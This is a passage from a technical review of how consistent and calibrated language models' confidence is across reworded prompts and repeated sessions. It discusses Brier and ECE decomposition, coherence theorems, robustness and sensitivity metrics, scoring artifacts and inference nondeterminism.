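The ECE has risen from 0 to 0.25 even though the Brier score has improved. Murphy's decomposition explains both changes. The averaged confidences sort the claims into groups that differ more in accuracy, which raises resolution from 0.0625 to 0.1667. But those confidences don't match the groups' actual accuracy, so the reliability penalty rises from 0 to 0.0885. The Brier score improves by the difference between the two increases, 0.0156, which is the variance between wordings.

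Averaging calibrated forecasts that disagree always destroys calibration, not just on these eight claims. If a forecast is calibrated, its Brier score is the uncertainty term minus the average squared distance of its confidences from the overall share of true claims. Averaging two forecasts that disagree reduces this average squared distance by the variance, $V$. If the result were still calibrated, its Brier score would be worse than the average score of the two original forecasts by $V$. But by the identity, it is better by $V$. Both can be true only if $V=0$, which means the forecasts never disagreed.

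*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) proves the result for weighted averages of any number of calibrated forecasts and shows that the average is underconfident. In the paper's example, one doctor sees only a patient's scan, another sees only the patient's blood test, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more than 90% sure, but the average of the two probabilities is still 90%.

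Averaging may do less harm to the calibration of real models, because they are seldom well calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Stephen Hora showing that averaging can improve calibration when individual forecasts are overconfident. Most language models in recent tests are overconfident, so averaging over wordings could improve both their ECE and their Brier score. A developer who starts with a well-calibrated model will probably have to recalibrate the averages.

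### Should confidence be consistent?

The variance identity shows that inconsistency does some harm on average. The argument that inconsistency is a mistake assumes that a model's confidence in a claim should be the probability of that claim given the evidence, and that a paraphrase or a new session changes neither the claim nor the evidence, so the confidence should stay the same.

Ideal Bayesian reasoners, who start with prior probabilities and update them on what they observe, satisfy the first premise automatically. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two such reasoners with the same prior and the same observations must reach the same conclusion, since nothing else enters the calculation. A language model in two separate sessions looks like such a pair, because its weights and everything it learned in training are the same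 in both.

The second premise is less secure, because a paraphrase can carry information about the person asking. Someone who writes "my chest feels tight, is it my heart?" is probably a patient. Someone who asks about "retrosternal pressure" is more likely to be a clinician, who may already have ruled out the harmless explanations. A model could reasonably give these two people different probabilities of heart disease. In contrast, the way a stranger asks when the Suez Canal opened reveals very little about the date.

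In an experiment, the evaluator usually chooses the wordings without regard to whether the claims are true. The wording then carries no information about the answer, so the evaluator counts any change in confidence as error. But the model isn't given this information, and it may be responding in a way that makes sense with ordinary users, whose wording does carry information. A fair test should therefore use only neutral paraphrases and claims that have nothing to do with the asker. Pres and colleagues, who argue for training models to be more consistent, accept that sensitivity to context is sometimes useful, but they leave open when requiring consistency would make models harmfully rigid.

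The first premise is hard to apply to reasoners with limited time and memory. A model can't use everything it learned on every question, and different wordings may lead it to recall different relevant facts. Satopää notes that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is an accurate assessment of some body of information, which need not be all the information available. The model's answers to the two wordings in the eight-claim example could be like the two doctors' estimates, each accurate given the information it took into account. However, the doctors had no access to each other's results, whereas the model had the same knowledge stored both times. The model made a mistake if "evidence" means everything it has learned, but not if "evidence" means only what it managed to recall. An overseer has good reason to prefer the first meaning, since they want the best estimate the model can produce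 and can ask more than once.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sample that reasoning at random. Two runs can follow different lines of thought and end with different confidence. Satopää has a model of noisy forecasters that fits this case quite well, in which each report is a random draw from a distribution centred on the forecaster's calibrated prediction. If the draws are independent and have variance $v$ around a mean $\mu$, the expected Brier score for the average of $k$ of them is

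$$(\mu-z)^2+\frac{v}{k}.$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the noise adds 0.0225 to the expected squared error of a single draw and 0.00225 to that of an average of ten. Whether the improvement justifies ten times the computation depends on the stakes, so it can be sensible for a reasoner with limited computation to accept some inconsistency.

By the same formula, a model that stored its first draw and repeated it forever would be perfectly consistent, but its expected Brier score would be no better than if it drew afresh each time. Averaging draws reduces the noise, whereas storing one only keeps the noise from showing up as variation between answers.

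Constant confidence also satisfies the norm, as the 95% model did. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency alone could produce a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they suggest also rewarding helpful, specific answers. Xia and colleagues instead pair consistency with sensitivity in evaluation. Their stability score is highest when answers with the same meaning get the same confidence, and their sensitivity score is high when answers with different meanings get different confidence. In their simulation, reporting 0.5 for everything gets a perfect stability score of 1.00 but a sensitivity score of 0.00. The oracle, which reports 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, gets 1.00 on both.

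That rules out constants, but it doesn't ensure accuracy. If the oracle is reversed, so that it reports 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one, both scores remain at 1.00 because they measure only the size of the differences in confidence. However, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

### Coherence and Dawid's theorem

Probability theory requires a reasoner's probabilities to be coherent. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) defines a set of probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. No distribution gives the same claim both 75% and 25%, so the model in the eight-claim example is incoherent across the two wordings. Coherence also covers related claims. A model that assigns 70% to the claim that the canal opened in 1869 can't coherently assign 60% to the claim that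 it opened in the 1860s. A model also can't coherently assign 95% to both a claim and its denial, so the model that assigns 95% to everything is incoherent on any such pair.

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) traces two classic arguments for coherence to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The first is about bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if claim 3 is true, and the model buys and sells tickets at prices equal to its confidence. It will buy the ticket for 75 cents under wording one and sell it back for 25 cents under wording two, losing 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. The second argument is about accuracy. If the model replaced both of its confidences in claim 3 with 50%, its total Brier penalty would fall from 0.625 to 0.5, again whether or not the claim is true. Predd and colleagues prove a similar result for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. For any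 incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better however the facts turn out, and no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way.

The theorem doesn't imply that coherent forecasts are accurate. In a comment printed with A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent, but in most places they will be wrong within days.

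Dawid proves that coherent forecasters can't expect such failures in themselves. Imagine a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns each evening whether it rained. An evaluator selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "days with a forecast near 30%". After $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the share of selected days on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for those days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, it is certain that

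$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0$$

if the selection goes on forever. In other words, a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run.

Dawid thought this counted against coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a median temperature for each day, which the actual temperature should exceed half the time, but it does so on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster must still give the next day a 50% chance of being warmer than its forecast median. The forecaster cannot coherently adjust future forecasts in light of the record, because the record was already part of the evidence behind them, and adjusting them again would give the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a statistical system, and replace them when they fail, even though this is incoherent.

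Kadane was less troubled. He replied that coherence is a very mild constraint, and that a full set of probabilities would already specify how the forecaster responds to every possible record, though he granted that no human could write down such a set. He also pointed out that Dawid's setup assumes perfect memory, since each day's information includes everything from the days before. A language model that starts a new session without a record of earlier ones doesn't meet that condition.

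A model also doesn't usually find out whether its previous answers were right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without such feedback, coherent people expect to be calibrated only under a further condition. For example, suppose a hundred statements come from a source that is equally likely to be entirely reliable or entirely fabricated. A coherent reader has 50% confidence in each statement, but knows in advance that this won't match the share of true statements, which will be either 0% or 100%.

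Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this is impossible. Suppose the probability of rain depends on the forecast $x$, and is $x+\tfrac12$ if $x$ is at most one half and $1-x$ otherwise. When the forecast is 30%, it rains 80% of the time, and when the forecast is 90%, it rains 10% of the time. The forecast differs from the actual probability for every value of $x$.

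A forecaster can guarantee calibration without coherence, however. Foster and Hart describe a method that produces calibrated forecasts for any sequence of weather and needs no knowledge of meteorology. The method has to choose some forecasts at random, so the same history can lead to different forecasts on different runs. When outcomes can react to forecasts in ways that make them wrong, a forecaster can guarantee calibration only by giving up consistency. Ordinary factual questions, such as when the Suez Canal opened, don't force this choice because their answers don't depend on anyone's forecast.

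*The calibration question* (1984) tries to remove the conflict between calibration and coherence. It rejects long-run frequency as a test of calibration and proposes a definition under which every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. That definition may suit a theory of rational belief, but it wouldn't show an overseer how often a model's answers are right. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, takes the more practical view that Bayesian statisticians need to be guided by both. Anyone testing a language model also needs to check both, since neither check can replace the other.

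### Calibration within each wording

It might seem that a stricter kind of calibration would close the gap. Overall figures can conceal errors that cancel. Suppose answers given at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time under formal wording and 70% of the time under casual wording. With equal numbers of each, the model appears perfectly calibrated at 80%, but people who write casually get answers that are less reliable than they look. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring calibration within each wording $w$:

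$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c,\ \text{wording}=w)=c.$$

For conversations, researchers can measure calibration at each turn instead of for each wording. The corresponding score, ECE@T, is the ECE of only the answers given at turn $T$.

This is an improvement, and a coherent forecaster who receives feedback would expect to pass, since Dawid's theorem allows the evaluator to select questions by their wording. The eight-claim example also passes, with an ECE of 0 under each wording. Claims 3 and 5 swap confidence levels between the wordings, but both are true, so each level still has the same number of true claims. Calibration within a wording constrains only those counts and doesn't compare a claim's confidence across wordings.

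Cross-calibration, a stricter condition that Roth and colleagues describe, does imply consistency. It tests calibration within groups of cases that share the same pair of forecasts. Among all claims that get 75% under wording one and 25% under wording two, the share that are true would have to be both 75% and 25%. That is impossible, so a model that meets the condition can't have any such claims. In the version of the example with thousands of claims, the ones like claim 3 are all true, so an evaluator with an answer key could show that neither confidence was right for them.

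Roth and colleagues note that two forecasts can both be calibrated on many subgroups of questions chosen in advance and still disagree substantially on individual cases, because the subgroups may not include the cases on which the forecasts differ. Their procedure instead uses as its subgroup the cases on which one forecast exceeds the other by more than some tolerance. It checks the real frequency for those cases and corrects whichever forecast is wrong. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process has to stop, and it stops only when the forecasts agree on nearly all cases.

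With a small tolerance, the procedure would raise the confidence in claims 3 and 5 to 100% under both wordings and leave the other six unchanged. The model would then be consistent, and its Brier score would improve from 0.1875 to 0.109. But its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.125, because only two of the three claims still at 75% are true and none of the three at 25% are. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their method guarantees agreement but not truth.

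## Confidence when the question is rephrased

Researchers who study rewording change different parts of a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence. Most reword the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer". Some reword the request for a confidence, and a few reword the question itself. A model can look consistent in one of these tests and not in another.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

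Xia and colleagues, who ran the broadest of these comparisons, propose three scores that need no answer key. As before, $f(y,x,t)$ is the confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$ under prompt $t$. Robustness measures how little that confidence varies when the prompt changes and the answer doesn't. For $N$ questions and $M$ equivalent prompts,

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{SD}\bigl(f(y_i,x_i,t_1),\dots,f(y_i,x_i,t_M)\bigr),$$

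where SD is the standard deviation. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the worst possible score is 0.5, not 0. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model hit that floor on a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti. Its answers to ten versions of the instruction all meant the same thing, but it stated 100% confidence in five of them and 0% in the other five.

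A high score can also hide large changes, because it is an average. The model in the eight-claim example would score 0.94 despite its two 50-point changes.

For the other two scores the prompt stays fixed and the answers vary. The model answers each question ten times, and a judge sorts the replies into groups with the same meaning. Let $G_i$ be the largest group for question $i$ and $S_i$ the smallest. Stability measures how little confidence varies within the largest group:

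$$\text{stability}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{SD}\bigl(f(y,x_i,t):y\in G_i\bigr).$$

Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between the two groups than within the largest one. If $\Delta(A,B)$ is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from $A$ and an answer from $B$, then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta(G_i,S_i)-\Delta(G_i,G_i)\bigr|.$$

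In one example, Xia and colleagues asked Llama-70B what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The correct answer is concave. The model's replies included "Concave lens", "Concave" and "Convex". It stated 0% confidence in both versions of "concave" and 100% in "convex", so its stability and sensitivity on this question were both a perfect 1.00. This is a real case of the reversed oracle from the previous section.

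### Ten confidence methods

Xia and colleagues tested ten open models and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on four sets of short factual questions. They compared ten ways of estimating confidence. Four of these, stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and P(IK), appeared in earlier sections. Boosted probability is also computed from the model's token probabilities. Platt scaling rescales the sequence likelihood with two numbers fitted on labelled answers. The attention and hidden scores each reduce the model's internal activity to one statistic and convert it to a probability. SAPLMA is a probe that reads the hidden state at the answer's last token, and Calib1 is a separate classifier that reads the question and answer as text.

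The table gives averages across models for PopQA, a question set on which the models did badly. One PopQA question is about the capital of Cao Wei, an ancient Chinese state.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Boosted probability | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
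| Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Calib1 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Nearly all the values in the robustness and stability columns are above 0.9, and nearly all those in the sensitivity column are low. Results on the other three question sets are similar. Stated confidence varied by about 2 points from one instruction to another, but it differed from actual accuracy by 61 points on average.

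P(IK) has a sensitivity of exactly zero because it reads only the question. For other methods, low sensitivity isn't always a fault. If a model gives two different wrong answers, both deserve low confidence, and this must happen often on a hard set like PopQA. Xia and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong with pairs in which only one was right. P(True) passed this check, with its sensitivity rising from 0.23 on the first kind of pair to 0.35 on the second. The sensitivity of stated confidence, the percentage a user would see, barely rose on these models, from 0.084 to 0.089.

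Xia and colleagues also checked whether their scores measure anything new, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scores rank all results in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Kendall's τ was 0.64 between ECE and the Brier score, but only 0.26 between sensitivity and AUROC, the established measure that sensitivity most resembles. They conclude that the new scores capture properties that existing ones miss.

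That seems right, but two other correlations suggest a less flattering explanation for part of it. Stability and sensitivity were negatively correlated (τ = −0.80), as were robustness and AUROC (τ = −0.33). Robustness, stability and sensitivity all depend on how widely a method spreads its confidences. If a method keeps its confidences in a narrow range, they can't vary much between prompts (high robustness), between equivalent answers (high stability) or between different answers (low sensitivity).

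Platt scaling shows the effect clearly because it rescales the sequence likelihood without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC stays at 0.84. Robustness still rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and sensitivity falls from 0.20 to 0.04, even though the model has not become more consistent. The attention score is one of the most robust methods in the table but one of the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while SAPLMA is the least robust and the best at distinguishing them.

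The high robustness of stated confidence probably has the same cause. On PopQA, stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.59, almost equal to its ECE, which happens when a model states close to 100% confidence nearly every time.

A fairer measure would compare the variation due to wording with the variation between questions. Suppose one model's confidence has a standard deviation of 30 points between questions and 5 points between wordings, while another's has a standard deviation of 2 points for both. The second model has the better robustness score, 0.98 against 0.95. But wording accounts for about 3% of the variance in the first model's confidence and half of it in the second's. The first model is the better choice for someone who uses confidence to pick which answers to check.

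### When the answer changes too

The robustness score compares confidence only across prompts that produce the same answer. Xia and colleagues used the answer to a default instruction as the reference and dropped every instruction that led to an answer with a different meaning. They kept 88% of the instructions on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ, 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA.

This keeps the claim fixed, as a test of confidence consistency must, but it also excludes the worst failures, in which rewording changes the answer. The ten instructions differed very little (two were "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question"), yet more than a third changed the answer on PopQA.

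Suppose six instructions produce answer A and four produce an incompatible answer B, all with 90% confidence. The score uses only the first six, so robustness is a perfect 1.00. If the model's probabilities are coherent, its confidence in A under the other four is at most 10%. Including those four would lower the score to 0.61 or less.

### Rewording the request for confidence

Stated confidence had another advantage in the main test. The model first answered the question, then received a separate request for its confidence, which was always worded the same way. When the answer also stayed the same, the model's input was nearly the same each time it gave its confidence.

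Xia and colleagues therefore ran a second test with seven versions of the confidence request. Some changed the scale, some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose from 13 expressions, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical variation rose from 1.4 points to 8.7. Some of this increase comes from converting words to numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 95%, so a model that answers 100% on a numerical scale and "Almost Certain" on the verbal one appears 5 points less confident on the second. Larger models' confidence varied less across the requests, and models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble when the expressions were presented as lettered options.

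*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The researchers kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They then paraphrased the request, and finally asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The average change was between 4 and 8 points, depending on the model and the request.

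That is a modest change, but it moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. If a firm released every answer above 80% unread, rewording its request would change whether someone read 40 to 90 answers in every thousand. These figures are rough, since 4% of 99 answers is four answers. Meyer and colleagues also don't report results for repeating the identical request, so some of the change in Claude's confidence may be ordinary sampling noise. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek, which they ran at temperature zero and which had the largest average change, 8.4 points.

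Calibration depended more on when the model was asked for its confidence than on how it was asked. DeepSeek's ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence along with the answer, and 0.133 when it was asked about the same answers in a second call. In the second case it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 91%.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much worse result, a correlation of only 0.126 between stated confidence under two request formats, where the test required at least 0.60. This can be consistent with the small average changes in the other studies. If a model's stated confidence varies more or less at random among 94%, 95% and 96%, it will never differ by more than 2 points between two requests, but the correlation will be close to zero. An overseer who applies a fixed threshold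 of 80% can ignore such differences, but not one who reads the 50 least confident answers out of 1,000, because the two requests would pick out almost unrelated sets of answers.

A model's overconfidence can be one of its more consistent traits. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models and drew its main confidence results from five with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, these five models answered between 16% and 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

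Karmakar and Chatterjee first asked five models to state their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, then repeated the test asking for a percentage. For four of the models, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points. For the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the question prompt because too few replies to the other versions contained a readable number.

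Rewording a task can stop a model from giving a readable confidence at all. On a sentiment test, Mistral-7B gave one in 94% to 99% of cases under three versions of the prompt, but in only 0.2% under a fourth. The versions differed only in how they worded the task, and the request for confidence that followed was identical. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% to 32%, which is still too low to be usable.

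A robustness score has no natural way to count a reply without a readable confidence score. If an evaluator leaves such replies out, the remaining ones may look perfectly consistent, and an average over all prompts would show that Mistral usually gives a score. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the share of readable replies separately for every combination of model, task and wording. That is sensible because an overseer whose software uses the fourth wording gets almost no confidence scores.

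### Rewording the question itself

Few studies reword the question and record confidence, although this is closest to what happens when two people ask the same thing. The main one is *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026). It uses ParaRel, a collection of facts that can each be expressed through several sentence templates, and compares a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence under two templates per fact.

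Stated confidence differed between templates by only 2.5 points on average. On a separate set of factual questions, the same model's stated confidence was almost always close to certainty, and its calibration error, measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE, was 0.778. Matta and colleagues conclude that the model's stated confidence is consistent only because it stays near the top of the scale. The share of 16 sampled answers that agree, which uses the whole scale, differed by 16.3 points between templates.

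Chance could account for much of that second figure. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time under both templates, the frequency of that answer will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average between two independent sets of 16 samples. Matta and colleagues partly address this concern with results from six other models, where the variation grew as they went from 4 samples to 16, whereas sampling noise should shrink.

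They also tested nine other models on a smaller set, which seems to have had about six wordings for each of 35 facts. The table shows the average spread in confidence across the wordings of a fact.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.207 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.545 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.314 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
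| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.170 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.287 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.363 | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.311 | 0.323 |

These are enormous spreads. Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence in its answer varied by 64 points when only the wording changed. The figures aren't comparable with the 2.5 points for Qwen, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers tends to be larger than the gap between two. They are still far larger than anything Xia and colleagues found when they reworded instructions. Size didn't help within the Llama family, where the spread in agreement rises steadily from the smallest model to the largest. (Matta and colleagues say at one point that smaller models are more sensitive to wording and at another that larger Llamas are. Their figures support the second statement.)

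The study also has the opposite problem from the dropped prompts. It uses the model's highest confidence in any sampled answer, whichever answer that is, so a model that moved from 90% confidence in A to 90% confidence in B would show no change.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared models' probabilities for answer options across paraphrases of the same sentence. The average correlation was above 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 0.2 for every other model. Most of the models were small or old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

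There seems to be no published test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is Meyer and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5, which didn't rephrase the questions. Better models may well be more consistent, but nobody has shown this for confidence. A convincing test wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could word each of a few hundred claims in several neutral ways and ask the model for the probability of the same claim each time. They would repeat each wording several times to measure the noise, then report the variation between wordings alongside the variation between claims.

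### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how the models are evaluated. Many studies extract answers with rigid rules or compare the probabilities of the option letters. If a new prompt leads a model to express the same answer differently, these methods can mark a right answer wrong.

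One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when the study graded answers by comparing option probabilities. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when another language model read the full replies and judged them. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

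Karmakar and Chatterjee found a severe case of the same problem. They asked models to reason step by step but scored only the first character of the reply, which was usually the start of a word like "The" or "Looking". Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 72% to 88%. When they searched the same replies for the final answer, they recovered 94% of the loss on average.

The objection is correct about a lot of older evidence, but it doesn't show that models answer individual questions consistently, and Hua and colleagues' own data suggest they don't. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 14% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy had varied by half a point, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Changing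 the template made some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong, much as claims 3 and 5 swapped places in the eight-claim example, so the average hardly moved.

Scoring errors affect confidence taken from token probabilities more than they affect stated confidence. An evaluator can check whether stated confidence is consistent across rephrasings without knowing which answers are right, so a faulty marking rule can't create an inconsistency, though it can still distort the ECE. Confidence taken from token probabilities depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. Suppose a model's first token is "B" with probability 30%, another option letter with probability 10%, and a word like "The" with probability 60%. Its raw confidence in B is 30%, but if the evaluator counts only the option letters, it is 30/40, or 75%. A prompt that discourages words before the letter could raise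 the raw figure to 75% without changing how the model divides its probability between the options.

Papers use the name ECE for both versions. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated both for 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, and the two differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on the sentiment test, the ECE was 0.891 (very poor calibration) by the raw definition and 0.066 (very good calibration) by the other.

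Paraphrasing a prompt can also break the formatting of a reply without changing the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked models to classify news stories and return the result in JSON. Under one paraphrase of the instructions, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies with usable JSON fell from 99% to 31%, although the categories it chose mostly stayed the same. They also ran the original prompt three times to measure how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same, a baseline that most studies of confidence lack.

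### Checking that paraphrases are equivalent

These tests mean little unless the wordings are equivalent. Two statements are usually considered equivalent if each implies the other, and two questions if they have the same correct answers.

A language model often writes the paraphrases and a person checks them. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two authors checked all 1,000 paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them. Because only one person reviewed them, we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

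The paper's sample question shows why a second reviewer might have questioned whether the paraphrases are equivalent. The original asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone could consistently think that free university would be fair and that governments have better uses for the money. "Financial burden" might also include rent. A model that answers yes to one paraphrase and no to the other, or gives them different probabilities, hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

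Xia and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not rewording the questions. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes their robustness scores weak evidence about reworded questions. They still had to decide which answers had the same meaning, and used GPT-4o to do so. Two people and GPT-5.5 then checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgments about whether an answer matched the reference, and 200 of its judgments about how to group answers. GPT-4o agreed with the two people on 93% and 90% of the reference judgments, and the people agreed with each other on 93%. The two people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of the groupings, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%. Approving a grouping is easier than producing one independently, so these approval rates are probably slightly too high.

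Errors in these checks can distort the results in either direction. If a judge puts "George Washington" and "Washington" in separate groups, a model with steady confidence will look insensitive to changes in its answer. If a reviewer accepts a paraphrase that changes the meaning, a model that responds to the change will look inconsistent. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions with short answers, which keep both risks low. The long arguments and research results that overseers most need help with are much harder to paraphrase without changing the meaning, because a small change in an assumption can make a true conclusion false.

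## Confidence and answers across repeated sessions

A model can change its answer, or its confidence in the same answer, even when the prompt stays the same, because the reply also depends on other things. Testers who repeat a prompt don't have to decide whether two wordings are equivalent.

### Why a fresh session can bring a different reply

Much of the variation comes from sampling, since two sessions can start with identical probabilities and still produce different text. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which should make every reply the same.

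Replies can still differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model's probabilities depend on an enormous number of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size can affect the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the unpredictability of online models to varying batch sizes, in an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect on any one probability is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

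*The Unseen Variable* describes a demonstration by the company in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies, though many may have differed only in phrasing. With software that fixes the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version of this software, compared with 61.5% for the original. LMSYS's version can also reproduce a random sample exactly. This helps researchers rerun experiments but doesn't make the model's confidence any more accurate.

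The model's input can change between sessions without the user's knowledge. Chat services can store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, and developers can put hidden instructions before the user's first message. A change in confidence may then be reasonable. For example, if a service has stored that a user has a heart condition, the model should give a different probability when that user asks about chest pain. A consistency test should therefore turn memory off and keep the hidden instructions fixed wherever the tester can control them.

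A provider can also replace the model without changing its name. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) lists silent updates among the reasons experiments on language models can't be repeated, and advises researchers to record the version, date, settings and raw replies.

### Noise and drift

Variation within one version of a model is noise, and a change between versions is drift. Let $c_{ivs}$ be the confidence in claim $i$ that version $v$ gives in session $s$. Then

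$$c_{ivs}=\mu_{iv}+e_{ivs},$$

where $\mu_{iv}$ is that version's average confidence in the claim over many sessions and $e_{ivs}$ is the deviation in this session. Noise is the variation in $e_{ivs}$, and drift is the change in $\mu_{iv}$ when $v$ changes. Averaging over sessions reduces noise but leaves drift untouched.

Someone who asks a model a question once before an update and once after it can't tell drift from ordinary variation between sessions. Suppose the model's confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 falls from 85% to 79%, and that this confidence normally varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single replies then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 6-point fall is unremarkable. If each figure is an average over ten sessions, the standard deviation of the difference is only 2.2 points, and drift becomes the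 more likely explanation.

Drift between versions can be justified, because a new version may have learned something relevant that should change its confidence. But a firm that chose its 80% confidence threshold by testing the old version needs to test the new one.

### Three measures of repeatability

The most direct measure of how much confidence varies between sessions is the within-question standard deviation. A tester asks for the model's confidence in each claim over several sessions, calculates the variance for each claim, averages the variances and takes the square root. If the result is 5 percentage points, a claim with an average confidence of 85% will fall below an 80% threshold in about one session in six, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

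Test–retest correlation is high if the claims with high confidence in the first session also have high confidence in the second. A shift that affects every claim equally doesn't change it, so if an update lowered every confidence by 10 points, the correlation would still be 1.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in confidence that comes from lasting differences between questions:

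$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

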